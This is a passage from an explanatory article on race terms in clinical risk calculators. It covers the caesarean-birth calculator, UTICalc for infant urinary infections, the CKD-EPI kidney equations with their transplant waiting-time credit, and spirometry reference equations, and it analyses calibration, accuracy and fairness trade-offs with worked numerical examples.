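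The two race coefficients are odds ratios of 0.51, so a Black or Hispanic woman had about half the predicted odds of a White woman with the same record. Published scores are consistent with this ratio. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (Kimani, 2024) gives a sample score of 48.2% with race and 64.5% without it, an odds ratio of 0.51. In *Automating Racism*, Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) interviewed a patient with a Hispanic mother and a White father who scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as White, an odds ratio of 0.52. CalcBee's *VBAC Risk Score Calculator* still offers the old equation, with an optional race field.

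These are the predictions for women aged 30 with a BMI of 30:

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean for breech, no vaginal births | 68.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Caesarean because labour stalled, no vaginal births | 54.1% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Caesarean for breech, vaginal birth since | 93.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The first two women in the top row differ only in race, and their scores differ by 16 points. A White woman's score would fall by the same amount if she were 17 years older or her BMI were 11 points higher. In the bottom row the gap is only 5 points, because a fixed odds ratio makes less difference to a chance that is already close to 100%.

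The gap was therefore widest for the women whose choice was most open to influence. Research by the MFMU Network had found that, among women with scores below 60%, those who attempted labour had twice as many complications as those who scheduled a caesarean. Some hospitals turned this finding into a rule. An obstetrician told Rubashkin and colleagues that one site's policy was to perform a caesarean on anyone who scored under 63%. Under such a policy, the White woman in the top row could attempt labour but the Black woman could not.

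### The 2021 version

Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, built the replacement from the same registry of births. Of the 11,687 women in their data, 74% gave birth vaginally. They selected predictors and estimated the model on a random half of the data, then checked it on the other half. The new model uses age, height, weight before pregnancy, the reason for the earlier caesarean, earlier vaginal births, and chronic hypertension that needs medication. The hypertension variable is new and has an adjusted odds ratio of 0.38.

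Grobman and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who gave birth vaginally has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new model's AUC was 0.75, the same as the old one's.

The hypertension term can't lower Black women's average score nearly as much as the old race term did, though people often describe the change as replacing race with hypertension. An odds ratio of 0.38 would lower a 69% chance by 23 points, to 46%, which is a large effect for women with the condition. But few women of childbearing age take medication for high blood pressure. If 5% of Black women and 1% of White women in the registry did, the hypertension term would lower the average score of Black women by only about 1 point more than that of White women, whereas the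 old race term lowered the score in the example by 16 points.

Refitting a model without race also differs from ignoring race in the old equation. Before 2021 some clinicians had begun to enter every patient as White, which gives the Black woman in the example 68.9%, the estimate for a White woman with the same clinical record. A refitted model instead gives her the average for all women with that record. If race still predicts the outcome among these women, the average is too high for Black women and too low for White women.

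### What happened after the change

Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, tested whether the new calculator affected American births. The national rate of vaginal birth after caesarean had already risen from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021, according to *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the existing rise look like an effect of the calculator. Hikade and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares the rates after a change with those expected from the earlier trend. They found no change in how many women attempted labour or gave birth vaginally, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups, with rate ratios between 0.99 and 1.04.

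The interviews by Rubashkin and colleagues suggest why. Some doctors used the score only to start a conversation, some had stopped using it, and some said it made no difference to patients who already had a strong preference. But a national average could hide an effect at the hospitals that enforced a cutoff. In an earlier survey of nurse-midwives, 40% said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and 21% reported cutoffs that prohibited or discouraged an attempt at labour.

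Success rates among women who attempted labour still differed, at 77.2% for White women, 75.0% for Hispanic women, 71.0% for Asian women and 67.0% for Black women. Compared with White women, the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.60 for Black women but 0.89 for Hispanic women. The 2007 equation had almost the same coefficient for both groups, and none for Asian women. In *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, by Adjei, McMillan and colleagues, Asian women had the highest success rate, at 81%, and Black women the lowest, at 61%. These figures aren't adjusted for age, weight or obstetric history, so they can't show that the old coefficients were wrong. They do suggest that group differences vary between places and periods, which is a problem for any race coefficient fitted once and then used everywhere for 14 years. The other coefficients have the same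 problem, because the current version of the calculator, MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, is still based on births between 1999 and 2002.

Adjei and colleagues also found that treated hypertension did not significantly predict the outcome in their patients, but the condition was so uncommon that this could easily be chance. They judged that the 2007 calculator had underestimated Black and Hispanic women's chances of success, because those who succeeded had lower scores than White women who succeeded. Like ProPublica's comparison of COMPAS scores, this can't show that the scores were too low, because even correct scores would be lower among the Black and Hispanic women who succeeded if those groups had lower success rates.

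*Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, a graduate conference abstract by McNealey, Steimle and Garcia, applied both calculators to 451 patients at an Atlanta hospital, 85% of them Black. With a cutoff of 60%, the old calculator favoured labour for 282 patients and the new one for only 172. This drop is surprising, because removing a term that lowered Black women's scores should have raised most of those scores. Higher weight or more hypertension among these patients might explain part of the drop, but the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

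### UTICalc

Urinary tract infections cause about 7% of the fevers that bring children under two to emergency departments. Babies can't produce a urine sample on request, so getting one quickly means inserting a catheter, which is uncomfortable. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh developed UTICalc in 2018 to help doctors decide which children need a catheter sample. The first version used five yes-or-no predictors: age under 12 months, temperature above 39°C, whether the child was a circumcised boy, whether the fever had another apparent source, and whether the child was Black. The tool recommended taking a sample if the estimated risk was 2% or more. MDedge reported that it could recommend the test for a child entered as White but advise against it if the same child was entered as Black.

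The American Academy of Pediatrics had included race in its guideline on urinary tract infections in young children since 2011, and retired the guideline in May 2021, according to *Race and Urinary Tract Infections in Young Children With Fever* (2022). In 2020, UTICalc's developers kept race in the model but added an alert for cases in which race determined the recommendation. They removed race from the model in 2022.

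The paper behind that decision, *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022), began with a review of 16 studies covering 17,845 children. In its main analysis of 11 studies, the odds of infection were 2.44 times as high for non-Black children as for Black children, and in the studies with the least risk of bias, 4.84 times as high. The ratio was about twice as large in the better studies, where one would expect it to be smaller if poor study design had created the difference.

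The paper then replaced race with two new predictors, a history of urinary infection and a fever of at least 48 hours. In the data used to build the model, the new version had an AUC of 0.80. It identified 96% of the infected children and correctly ruled out 35% of the others, nearly the same rates as the original. Clay Smith, who reviewed the paper for the site JournalFeed, quotes its authors as saying that race and infection seemed associated but that they felt "compelled to search for other factors". They expected the new version to increase testing of Black children by 18% without finding more infections.

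### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle the question

Two models can have the same AUC because they contain the same information, or because they contain different information of equal value. Suppose there are 2,000 children in each of two groups, half of each group has had a long fever, and both group and fever affect the risk of some infection:

| | A, long fever | A, short fever | B, long fever | B, short fever | AUC |
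|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10% | |
| Score from group only | 37.5% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0.63 |
| Score from fever only | 37.5% | 17.5% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 0.63 |
| Score from both | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.69 |

If a developer replaced group with fever, the AUC would not change, and both models would be well calibrated over all 4,000 children. But fever is equally common in both groups, so it provides no information about group, and the odds of infection are exactly three times as high in group A as in group B whether the fever is long or short. The developer would have replaced one useful predictor with another, and a model with both would be better than either.

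One way to detect this is to refit the new model with race added back in. If race adds no information, its odds ratio will be close to 1. In the example it would be 3. The odds ratio and its margin of error are more informative than the change in AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks people and may barely change when a predictor affects few of them. Even so, a refit could easily miss a moderate difference, because only 398 of the 1,552 children used to build the new UTICalc were Black. If the model handles some other predictor badly, the odds ratio for race may also reflect that error, as it could in the regressions on COMPAS scores.

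The other check is calibration within groups. Of the children whose score based on fever alone is 37.5%, 50% in group A and 25% in group B have the infection, so the score is 12.5 points too low for group A and 12.5 points too high for group B. A discrepancy like this would show that race still adds information beyond the score. Finding no discrepancy would be weaker evidence that race adds nothing to the clinical variables, because errors can cancel among children who have the same score for different reasons.

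The abstracts of both replacement papers report accuracy for all patients together, and neither mentions refitting the model with race or checking calibration by race. Grobman and colleagues describe the birth calculator's calibration as excellent, but the fever-only model in the example would also be well calibrated across all patients. The AUC of 0.75 doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because the old and new birth models also came from samples of different sizes and treated weight differently.

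A later paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), came closer. Its supplement reports the difference between the expected calibration errors for Black and non-Black children, for both versions of UTICalc. Expected calibration error normally measures the size of errors but not their direction, so the difference can be zero even when a model underestimates one group's risk and overestimates the other's. In the example, the fever-only score is wrong by an average of 10 points in both groups, so the difference is zero.

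### Could the new predictors account for race?

*Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* (Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although the study wasn't designed to examine race. It followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had a urinary tract infection. Nine of the 111 had a history of urinary infection, compared with 124 of the 2,450 others, an odds ratio of 1.7. The odds ratio for a fever of 48 hours or more was 1.2.

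If these odds ratios are right, the two predictors are too weak to explain the difference between Black and non-Black children. Even if every child in one group had both risk factors and no child in the other had either, the odds of infection would differ by a factor of only about 1.9. The real groups can't differ nearly that much in either risk factor, yet the review's pooled figure was 2.44. This isn't conclusive, because the numbers are small and the 95% interval for a history of infection runs from about 0.8 to 3.4. The pooled figure also compares raw rates of infection, and predictors that UTICalc already used, such as circumcision, may explain part of it. Still, race would probably have kept much of its coefficient in a refit.

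The study's results on the tool's general accuracy were favourable, with an AUC of 0.84 for version 3. At the 2% threshold, the tool would have missed 4 infections while recommending 1,719 urine tests. The hospitals' own doctors missed 2 with 1,157 tests, so the tool would not have helped them much, though it might help doctors who see fewer children. Since 2023, UTICalc has recommended testing when the estimated risk is above 5% and deciding jointly with the parents when it is between 2% and 5%. A strict 5% threshold would have cut tests to 731 but missed 20 infections.

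The calibration results are less clear. The model predicted about 132 infections and 111 occurred, a ratio of observed to predicted infections of 0.84. This is overprediction, although Kinlin and colleagues call it underprediction. They report no results by race.

### Who gets missed and who gets tested

Smith, Kshetrapal and colleagues (2023), in *External Validation of the UTICalc with and Without Race*, compared the two versions on 185 children with infections and 197 without, all from one emergency department. The AUC was 0.73 for the old version, which included race, and 0.74 for the new one. The old version missed 12 infections, 10 of them in Black children. The new one missed 6, 2 of them in Black children.

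The fall from 10 to 2 could have happened even if the old version had estimated everyone's risk correctly, so it doesn't prove that the old version underestimated Black children's risk. Suppose that, for some combination of symptoms, 4% of non-Black children and 1.7% of Black children have an infection, which is an odds ratio of about 2.4. With race in the model, only the non-Black children pass the 2% threshold for testing, so every missed infection is in a Black child. Without race, if a quarter of the children are Black, everyone scores 3.4% and gets a test. No infections are then missed, but finding one takes 59 catheter samples among Black children and 25 among the others.

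Anderson and colleagues counted both sides of this exchange. Their criterion was equal opportunity, here an equal chance of a test recommendation for infected children of every race. The gap between Black and non-Black children fell from 44 percentage points to 14, though the margins of error were wide. These are the recommendations that changed between the two versions:

| | Black children | Non-Black children |
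|---|---|---|
| Catheter sample only with the new version | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter sample only with the old version | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |
| Net change in samples | +20 of 112 | −27 of 180 |

The recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children, about a quarter, while the overall rate of testing barely changed. The rate for Black children rose by a net 18 percentage points. *Measuring and Reducing Racial Bias in a Pediatric Urinary Tract Infection Model* (Anderson, Shaikh and Visweswaran, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, compared the two versions on several fairness criteria and found that no version could improve on all of them at once.

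In the 2026 paper, Anderson and colleagues then tested whether patients were better off with the new version. They mapped the possible sequences of testing, treatment and return visits as a decision tree, gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and averaged the values, weighted by probability, to get an expected utility. This was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one, a difference well within what chance could produce. The gap in expected utility between Black and non-Black children didn't change significantly either. They concluded that a model's predictions can become fairer without outcomes becoming fairer.

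That conclusion is right in principle, but the study's design made it hard to reach any other. The values came from medical bills: $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, about $24 for the catheter and $4 for antibiotics. A missed infection cost only a second visit and the antibiotics. The tree had no separate cost for pain, kidney damage or a dangerous bloodstream infection. The researchers also tuned the values so that testing and not testing were equally good at a risk of 2%. Children whose recommendation changed often had risks near that threshold, where the two choices had nearly equal value. Each version's utility was calculated from its own predicted risks, so errors in its predictions for Black children would not necessarily have lowered its utility.

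### The case for removing race anyway

One argument for both replacements, even if race improves the predictions, is that the recorded outcome may itself reflect unequal care. Doctors find a urinary infection only if they test for it. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* (Kyaw, De La Cueva and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2002 and 2012 doctors tested 26% of White girls with fevers but only 13 to 19% of Black and Hispanic girls. The difference had disappeared by 2021. If 6% of the girls in each of two groups had infections, and doctors tested a random 26% of one group and 13% of the other, the records would show infections in 1.6% of the first group and 0.8% of the second. A model that counted the untested girls as healthy would estimate half the risk for the second group. *Accounting for bias in medical data helps prevent AI from amplifying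 racial disparity* (Derek Smith, 2024) describes the same problem in data on sepsis.

For urinary infections, however, this probably isn't the main explanation. In the example, 6% of the tested girls in each group have an infection, so the bias disappears among children who were tested, and UTICalc's developers used urine cultures to determine which children were infected. If doctors had been testing Black children only when they looked especially ill, infections should also have been more common among the Black children they tested. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* instead reported infections in 2.4% of the Black children tested and 3.3% of the White children, and found no sign that doctors were missing more infections in Black children. According to Clay Smith, the 2022 review also described bias as an unlikely explanation.

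The argument is stronger for births. Whether an attempt at labour succeeds depends partly on when the doctor decides to stop it and operate. If doctors give up sooner on Black women, race will predict failure even if the women themselves do not differ. A calculator that includes race will then predict a lower chance of success for Black women, which gives doctors a reason not to let them try. Kimani adds that the developers found marital status and insurance to be predictors too, but left them out. Evidently they did not include a variable just because it was predictive, so they could have left out race as well.

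Race is also an unreliable input. One clinician told Rubashkin and colleagues that a patient with any African ancestry would probably be entered as African American. The doctor of the patient who scored 40% or 56% encouraged her to identify as White, because marking Hispanic would "knock you down a few points". At a hospital with a cutoff, that choice could determine whether she was allowed to attempt a vaginal birth. Patients didn't always know that the score used race. A Black patient who scored 25% learned that race was one of the reasons only after pressing her obstetrician to explain. Another Black patient, who scored 12%, found a doctor who supported her and gave birth vaginally. A strict cutoff would have prevented her attempt, though one success doesn't show that the 12% estimate was wrong.

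For infants, the argument from harm is that a missed infection, which can scar a kidney or spread to the blood, is worse than an unnecessary catheter, which causes discomfort and a small risk of infection. If the race term is wrong, the missed infections occur mainly in Black children. This is a good reason for caution about a low score, but doctors could also respond by lowering the threshold for everyone. Removing race instead means that more Black children and fewer non-Black children get a catheter. If Black children's risk really is lower, many of the extra tests will be negative. Clay Smith considered the change reasonable, mainly because race is so hard to define, but wanted follow-up studies on whether it leads to too much testing of Black children.

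Clinical variables can reflect some of the same past differences in care that race did. The University of Pittsburgh's *UTICalc Version 3.0* counts an earlier infection only if a parent reports it or a record documents it, so a girl whose doctors never tested her has no earlier infection to enter. The new birth calculator treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, although Rubashkin and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary caesareans.

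## Kidney function: a race coefficient that depends on the blood marker

It is unclear from the abstracts of the papers behind the birth and infection calculators whether race still predicted the outcome once the new variables were in the model. Kidney researchers have tested this directly, because they can measure kidney function in volunteers and compare the result with an estimate from a blood test. From 2009, a standard American equation multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. A race term improves estimates based on creatinine, the usual blood marker, but not those based on another marker, cystatin C.

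### Estimating filtration from creatinine

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A healthy young adult filters about 100 ml or more, and a rate that stays below 60 ml counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly takes hours, because staff must inject a substance that the kidneys remove and track how fast it clears. Laboratories therefore usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that the kidneys filter out.

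Blood creatinine rises when the kidneys filter less, but also when the body makes more of it. In a stable patient, the level is roughly production divided by filtration. So someone who makes 10% more creatinine than another person with equally good kidneys will have a level about 10% higher, and will seem to have worse kidneys.

The 2009 equation came from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dl, it is:

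GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

The same group's 2021 equation has no race term:

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4 mg/dl, the 2009 equation gives an estimated GFR of 141 × 0.2005 × 0.6521 = 18.4 if he is not Black, and 18.4 × 1.159 = 21.4 if he is. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.2029 × 0.6886 = 19.8 in either case. The difference matters because Americans not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a transplant only when their GFR falls to 20.

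| Man aged 60 | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated GFR at creatinine 3.4, Black | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| Estimated GFR at creatinine 3.4, not Black | 18.4 | 19.8 |
| Creatinine at which GFR reaches 20, Black | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Creatinine at which GFR reaches 20, not Black | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The 2021 equation still uses sex. A woman of 60 with a creatinine level of 3.4 gets an estimate of 14.9, 25% below the man's. The sex adjustment at this level is therefore larger than the race adjustment ever was.

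### What the coefficient compares

In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had a measured GFR about 16% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The factor of 1.159 reflects this difference and does not imply that Black people have better kidneys in general.

The raw difference in those studies was in the opposite direction. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) reports an average measured GFR of 55.5 among the 2,601 Black participants and 73.2 among the 5,653 others. This gap is weak evidence about the general population, since 17% of the others were candidates to donate a kidney, compared with under 3% of the Black participants. But it shows that a group can have lower kidney function on average and still have a coefficient above 1.

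The race coefficient depends on the blood marker because it corrects for whatever affects the marker's level besides filtration. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, note that the original explanation for Black Americans' higher creatinine was a conjecture that they had greater muscle mass. If muscle mass fully explained the difference, measuring it would make the race term unnecessary.

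Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested this on 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. Average measured GFR was almost the same in the two groups, at 47 and 49, but Black participants had higher creatinine. Hsu and colleagues fitted a model for measured GFR with creatinine, age, sex and race, then added other measurements to see how far the race coefficient fell:

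| Added to creatinine, age and sex | Measured GFR of Black participants relative to others |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% higher |
| Body mass index | 13.8% higher |
| Fat-free mass | 12.4% higher |
| Height | 12.0% higher |
| Creatinine excreted in urine over 24 hours | 10.7% higher |
| Phase angle, an electrical measure of body composition | 10.5% higher |
| The last four together | 8.7% higher |

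About two thirds of the race coefficient remained after the researchers added every predictor they could. The model is a linear regression on the logarithm of GFR, so non-collapsibility doesn't complicate this comparison as it would with odds ratios. Measurement error might, because a single day's urine collection and an electrical estimate of fat-free mass are imperfect measures of how much creatinine a person makes. Imperfect measurement leaves part of a variable's effect in the race coefficient, as it did in the earlier example where hypertension was half-recorded. The remaining 8.7% therefore doesn't show that muscle and creatinine production explain only a third of the difference.

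Earlier research had suggested that Black patients' kidneys secrete less creatinine into the urine by a route other than filtration, which could help explain their higher blood creatinine, but Hsu and colleagues found no such difference in secretion. Genes may account for some of the remaining difference in blood creatinine. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to variants of a gene involved in making creatine, the substance from which creatinine forms.

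Genetic ancestry improved the estimates as much as race did. In a model with ancestry in place of race, measured GFR was 1.6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of African ancestry. At the Black participants' median of 82.6% African ancestry, this compounds to about 14%, close to the race coefficient. When Hsu and colleagues tested the models on held-out participants, 42% of the estimates for Black participants were within 10% of measured GFR with either race or ancestry, compared with 31% with neither. They never put race and ancestry in the same model, so the results don't show how much of the race coefficient would remain after adjusting for ancestry.

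### Changing the marker

Cystatin C is a small protein that cells throughout the body release and the kidneys filter out. Hsu and colleagues found that, among people with the same measured GFR, age and sex, creatinine was 10.7% higher in Black participants than in others, but cystatin C was only 0.03% higher.

These figures nearly determine the race coefficients. A creatinine equation raises the creatinine level to a power of about −1.2, so a level that is 10.7% too high for reasons unrelated to the kidneys makes the estimate of kidney function too low by a factor of 1.107^1.2, or 1.13. Correcting this requires a race coefficient of about 13%, which is almost what Hsu and colleagues found. A marker with no such excess needs no correction, and when they added race to a cystatin C equation, the race coefficient was −1.6%, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 1.4%.

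Race adds information about GFR once creatinine, age and sex are known, but little or none once cystatin C, age and sex are known. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR without the Inclusion of Race and Sex*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues presented an equation that uses neither race nor sex. It was more accurate than the commonly used equations in cohorts from Europe, the United States and Africa.

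Inker and colleagues compared the available equations in 4,050 people from 12 studies, 14% of them Black. These are the median errors in ml per minute:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| The same, with the race factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
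| Creatinine refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C without race (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both markers with race (2012) | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
| Both markers refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Some hospitals had dropped the factor of 1.159 and kept the rest of the 2009 equation, which put all the new error in Black patients' estimates. Refitting the equation raised everyone's estimate by about 3.5, making estimates more accurate for Black patients and less accurate for other patients. The difference between the groups stayed at 7.6. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, from 0 to 100%. This moved error from one group to the other but didn't change the difference between them, as expected if a model without race averages the groups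 in proportion to their shares.

Using cystatin C reduces the difference itself. With both markers and no race term, the difference is 3.0, less than half that of the 2021 creatinine equation. With cystatin C alone, it is only 0.8, but individual estimates are less reliable. Among Black participants, 85% of estimates from cystatin C alone were within 30% of measured GFR, compared with 91% with both markers.

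That measure of accuracy can hide the problem with creatinine. Under the 2021 creatinine equation, 87% of estimates in each group were within 30% of measured GFR, but the errors tended to be in opposite directions.

The first row also gives some support to critics of the old equation, because the race factor was too large for these participants. The factor changed Black participants' median error by 10.8, but a change of 7.6 would have been enough to match the other group's error, which suggests a factor of roughly 1.11. Inker and colleagues found that differences in how the studies measured GFR could explain the overestimate among Black participants, but not the difference between the groups.

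### The dispute over the 2021 equation

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on race in kidney estimates. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force weighed accuracy against five other considerations, including the availability of tests and the consequences for care. It recommended that every American laboratory adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. Estimates without race were more accurate when they used cystatin C, but few laboratories routinely measured it, and Hsu and colleagues mention unresolved problems with its cost and standardisation.

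Supporters of the change object to treating a social category as a biological one. Under the old equation, a patient with one Black parent received either the whole 15.9% increase or none of it. Supporters also warn that overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis, a referral to a specialist and a place on the transplant list. Inker and colleagues considered the new equation accurate enough for many clinical decisions because its errors were generally smaller than the accepted margin of 30%.

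Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from creatinine equations, because removing it would add a systematic error. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues that the original equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. This argument appeals to separation, which compares people with the same outcome. The 2021 equation instead satisfies conditional parity, because it gives the same estimate to people with the same creatinine, age and sex.

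Williams also cites a projection that 5.51 million White and other non-Black adults would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease. Inker and colleagues projected a smaller net fall of about 3.2 million among non-Black adults, and a rise of about 0.6 million among Black adults. Underestimating kidney function can lead doctors to withhold a drug that a patient could safely take, and overestimating it can expose a patient to a drug that their kidneys can't clear.

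In Inker and colleagues' comparison, the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, as news reports often say. The error was 3.7 ml/min/1.73 m², but the 2021 creatinine equation underestimated their kidney function by almost the same amount. Supporters of the change therefore have to argue that overestimation does more harm, or object to using race at all. The first argument is stronger for transplant referral, where delay can harm patients, than for drug doses.

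Even when race adds nothing to a cystatin C estimate of present kidney function, it can still help to predict kidney failure. I.M. Matters (2022), a newsletter of the American College of Physicians, reports a study of the risk of kidney failure among people with the same estimated GFR. When GFR was estimated from both creatinine and cystatin C, the risk was 2.8 times as high for Black patients as for others. When it was estimated from creatinine alone, with no race term, the risk was 1.3 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap was probably smaller with creatinine alone because that equation underestimates Black patients' GFR, which partly offsets their higher risk at any given level of kidney function.

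This creates a conflict between accuracy and access to transplants. In UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*, the nephrologist Elaine Ku says that the creatinine equation without race may do the most to narrow racial differences in waiting time accrued before dialysis. The combined equation estimates kidney function more accurately but left some of that difference in place. Ku wants the finding confirmed in other groups of patients. If it holds, the less accurate equation helps because its error favours patients whose disease tends to progress faster. An explicit change to the threshold of 20 could also favour them.

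### Giving back waiting time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned GFR estimates that include race. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old estimates had delayed. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, a hospital has to document a date when the candidate's estimated GFR was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or less without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from that date. The man in the example would qualify, because his estimate is 21.4 with the race term and 19.8 without it.

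Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in 2026, using records of 181,314 candidates. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that 21,119 received credit, with a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. Rates then declined slowly and at the same pace for Black and other candidates, so the relative gain seems to have lasted. The ban on race-based estimates took effect halfway through the single year of data before the policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the policy's effect.

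Waiting time determines priority for a limited supply of kidneys, so some of this gain would be expected to come from transplants that other candidates would have received. If all of it had, the others would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings, since there were more than twice as many of them. The 95% interval for their change runs from −1.8 to 0.7, which excludes a loss that large but not one of up to 1.8. The total number of transplants was growing at the time, which may have reduced any effect.

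The credit also covers more than the delay that the race term caused. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes an earlier study that estimated this delay from the rate at which patients' kidney function declined, and found a median of 0.5 years. A credit runs from the qualifying blood test to the date when the candidate's waiting time originally began, so it can also include months or years lost to late referral, though the old estimates may have caused some of the late referrals.

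The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit, and that 7,484 of those who did had a transplant during the study. Some candidates without credit had no earlier blood tests because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. A remedy that depends on old test results tends to miss the people who had the least medical care. For others, the records may have been too hard to find. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients received credit, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

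*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) also reports that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for estimates without race in decisions about medication as well. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the race factor. This version is more accurate for most Europeans, but it had the largest error for Black patients in Inker and colleagues' comparison. The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C, which would reduce that error.

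## Lung function: scores made equal by design

The kidney equations estimate something that doctors can't easily measure, whereas a lung test measures the volume of air directly, in litres. Doctors then use an equation to predict the volume a healthy person of the same build would blow out, and the score is how far the measurement is from that prediction. Including race in this equation makes the groups' scores equal and omitting it makes them unequal, which is the reverse of the usual effect.

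### From a breath to a score

In spirometry, a person takes a deep breath and blows into a machine as hard and for as long as possible. The machine records the forced vital capacity (FVC), the total volume of air exhaled, and the FEV1, the volume exhaled in the first second. In obstructive diseases such as asthma, air leaves the lungs slowly, so FEV1 is low relative to FVC. In restrictive diseases, the lungs hold less air, so both volumes fall.

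Tall people have bigger lungs than short people, and everyone's volumes decline with age. Doctors therefore use a reference equation, which predicts the volume of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and in some versions the same race. They report the result either as a percentage of the predicted volume or as a z-score:

z = (measured volume − predicted volume) / standard deviation among healthy people

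Current equations also allow for skewed distributions, but the principle is the same. The lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the healthy reference population, a z-score of about −1.64. One healthy person in 20 falls below it by definition, so a low result is a reason to investigate but isn't enough for a diagnosis.

According to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, Black people have lung volumes 12 to 15% lower than White people of the same age, sex and height. Suppose healthy men of a certain age and height blow an average of 4.0 litres in group A and 3.4 litres in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres in each. A laboratory could use each group's average as the reference for that group, or group A's average for everyone. It could also pool the groups with equal weight, which gives an average of 3.7 litres and a standard deviation of 0.58 litres.

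| Reference | Healthy men below the limit, A | Healthy men below the limit, B | z-score for 2.9 litres, A | z-score for 2.9 litres, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 5% | 5% | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Group A's for everyone | 5% | 33% | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Pooled | 0.6% | 9.4% | −1.4 | −1.4 |

When each group has its own reference, healthy men in each group have an average z-score of zero, and 5% of them fall below the limit. Unconditional parity holds among healthy people because the equation subtracts the difference between the groups. The 4-point shift in the first hypertension example worked in much the same way, and it had the same drawback. Two men of the same age and height with the same measurements get different scores, and only the man in group A has an abnormal result. The pooled reference gives them the same score, so conditional parity holds, but healthy men in group B are about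 15 times as likely as those in group A to fall below the limit.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, describe race-specific and race-averaged equations in these terms. Strictly, race-specific scores are equal across groups only among healthy people. If one group has more lung disease, a larger share of its members will fall below the limit, as they should in a test for disease. A race-specific equation is better described as equalising false positive rates, since 5% of healthy people in each group get an abnormal result.

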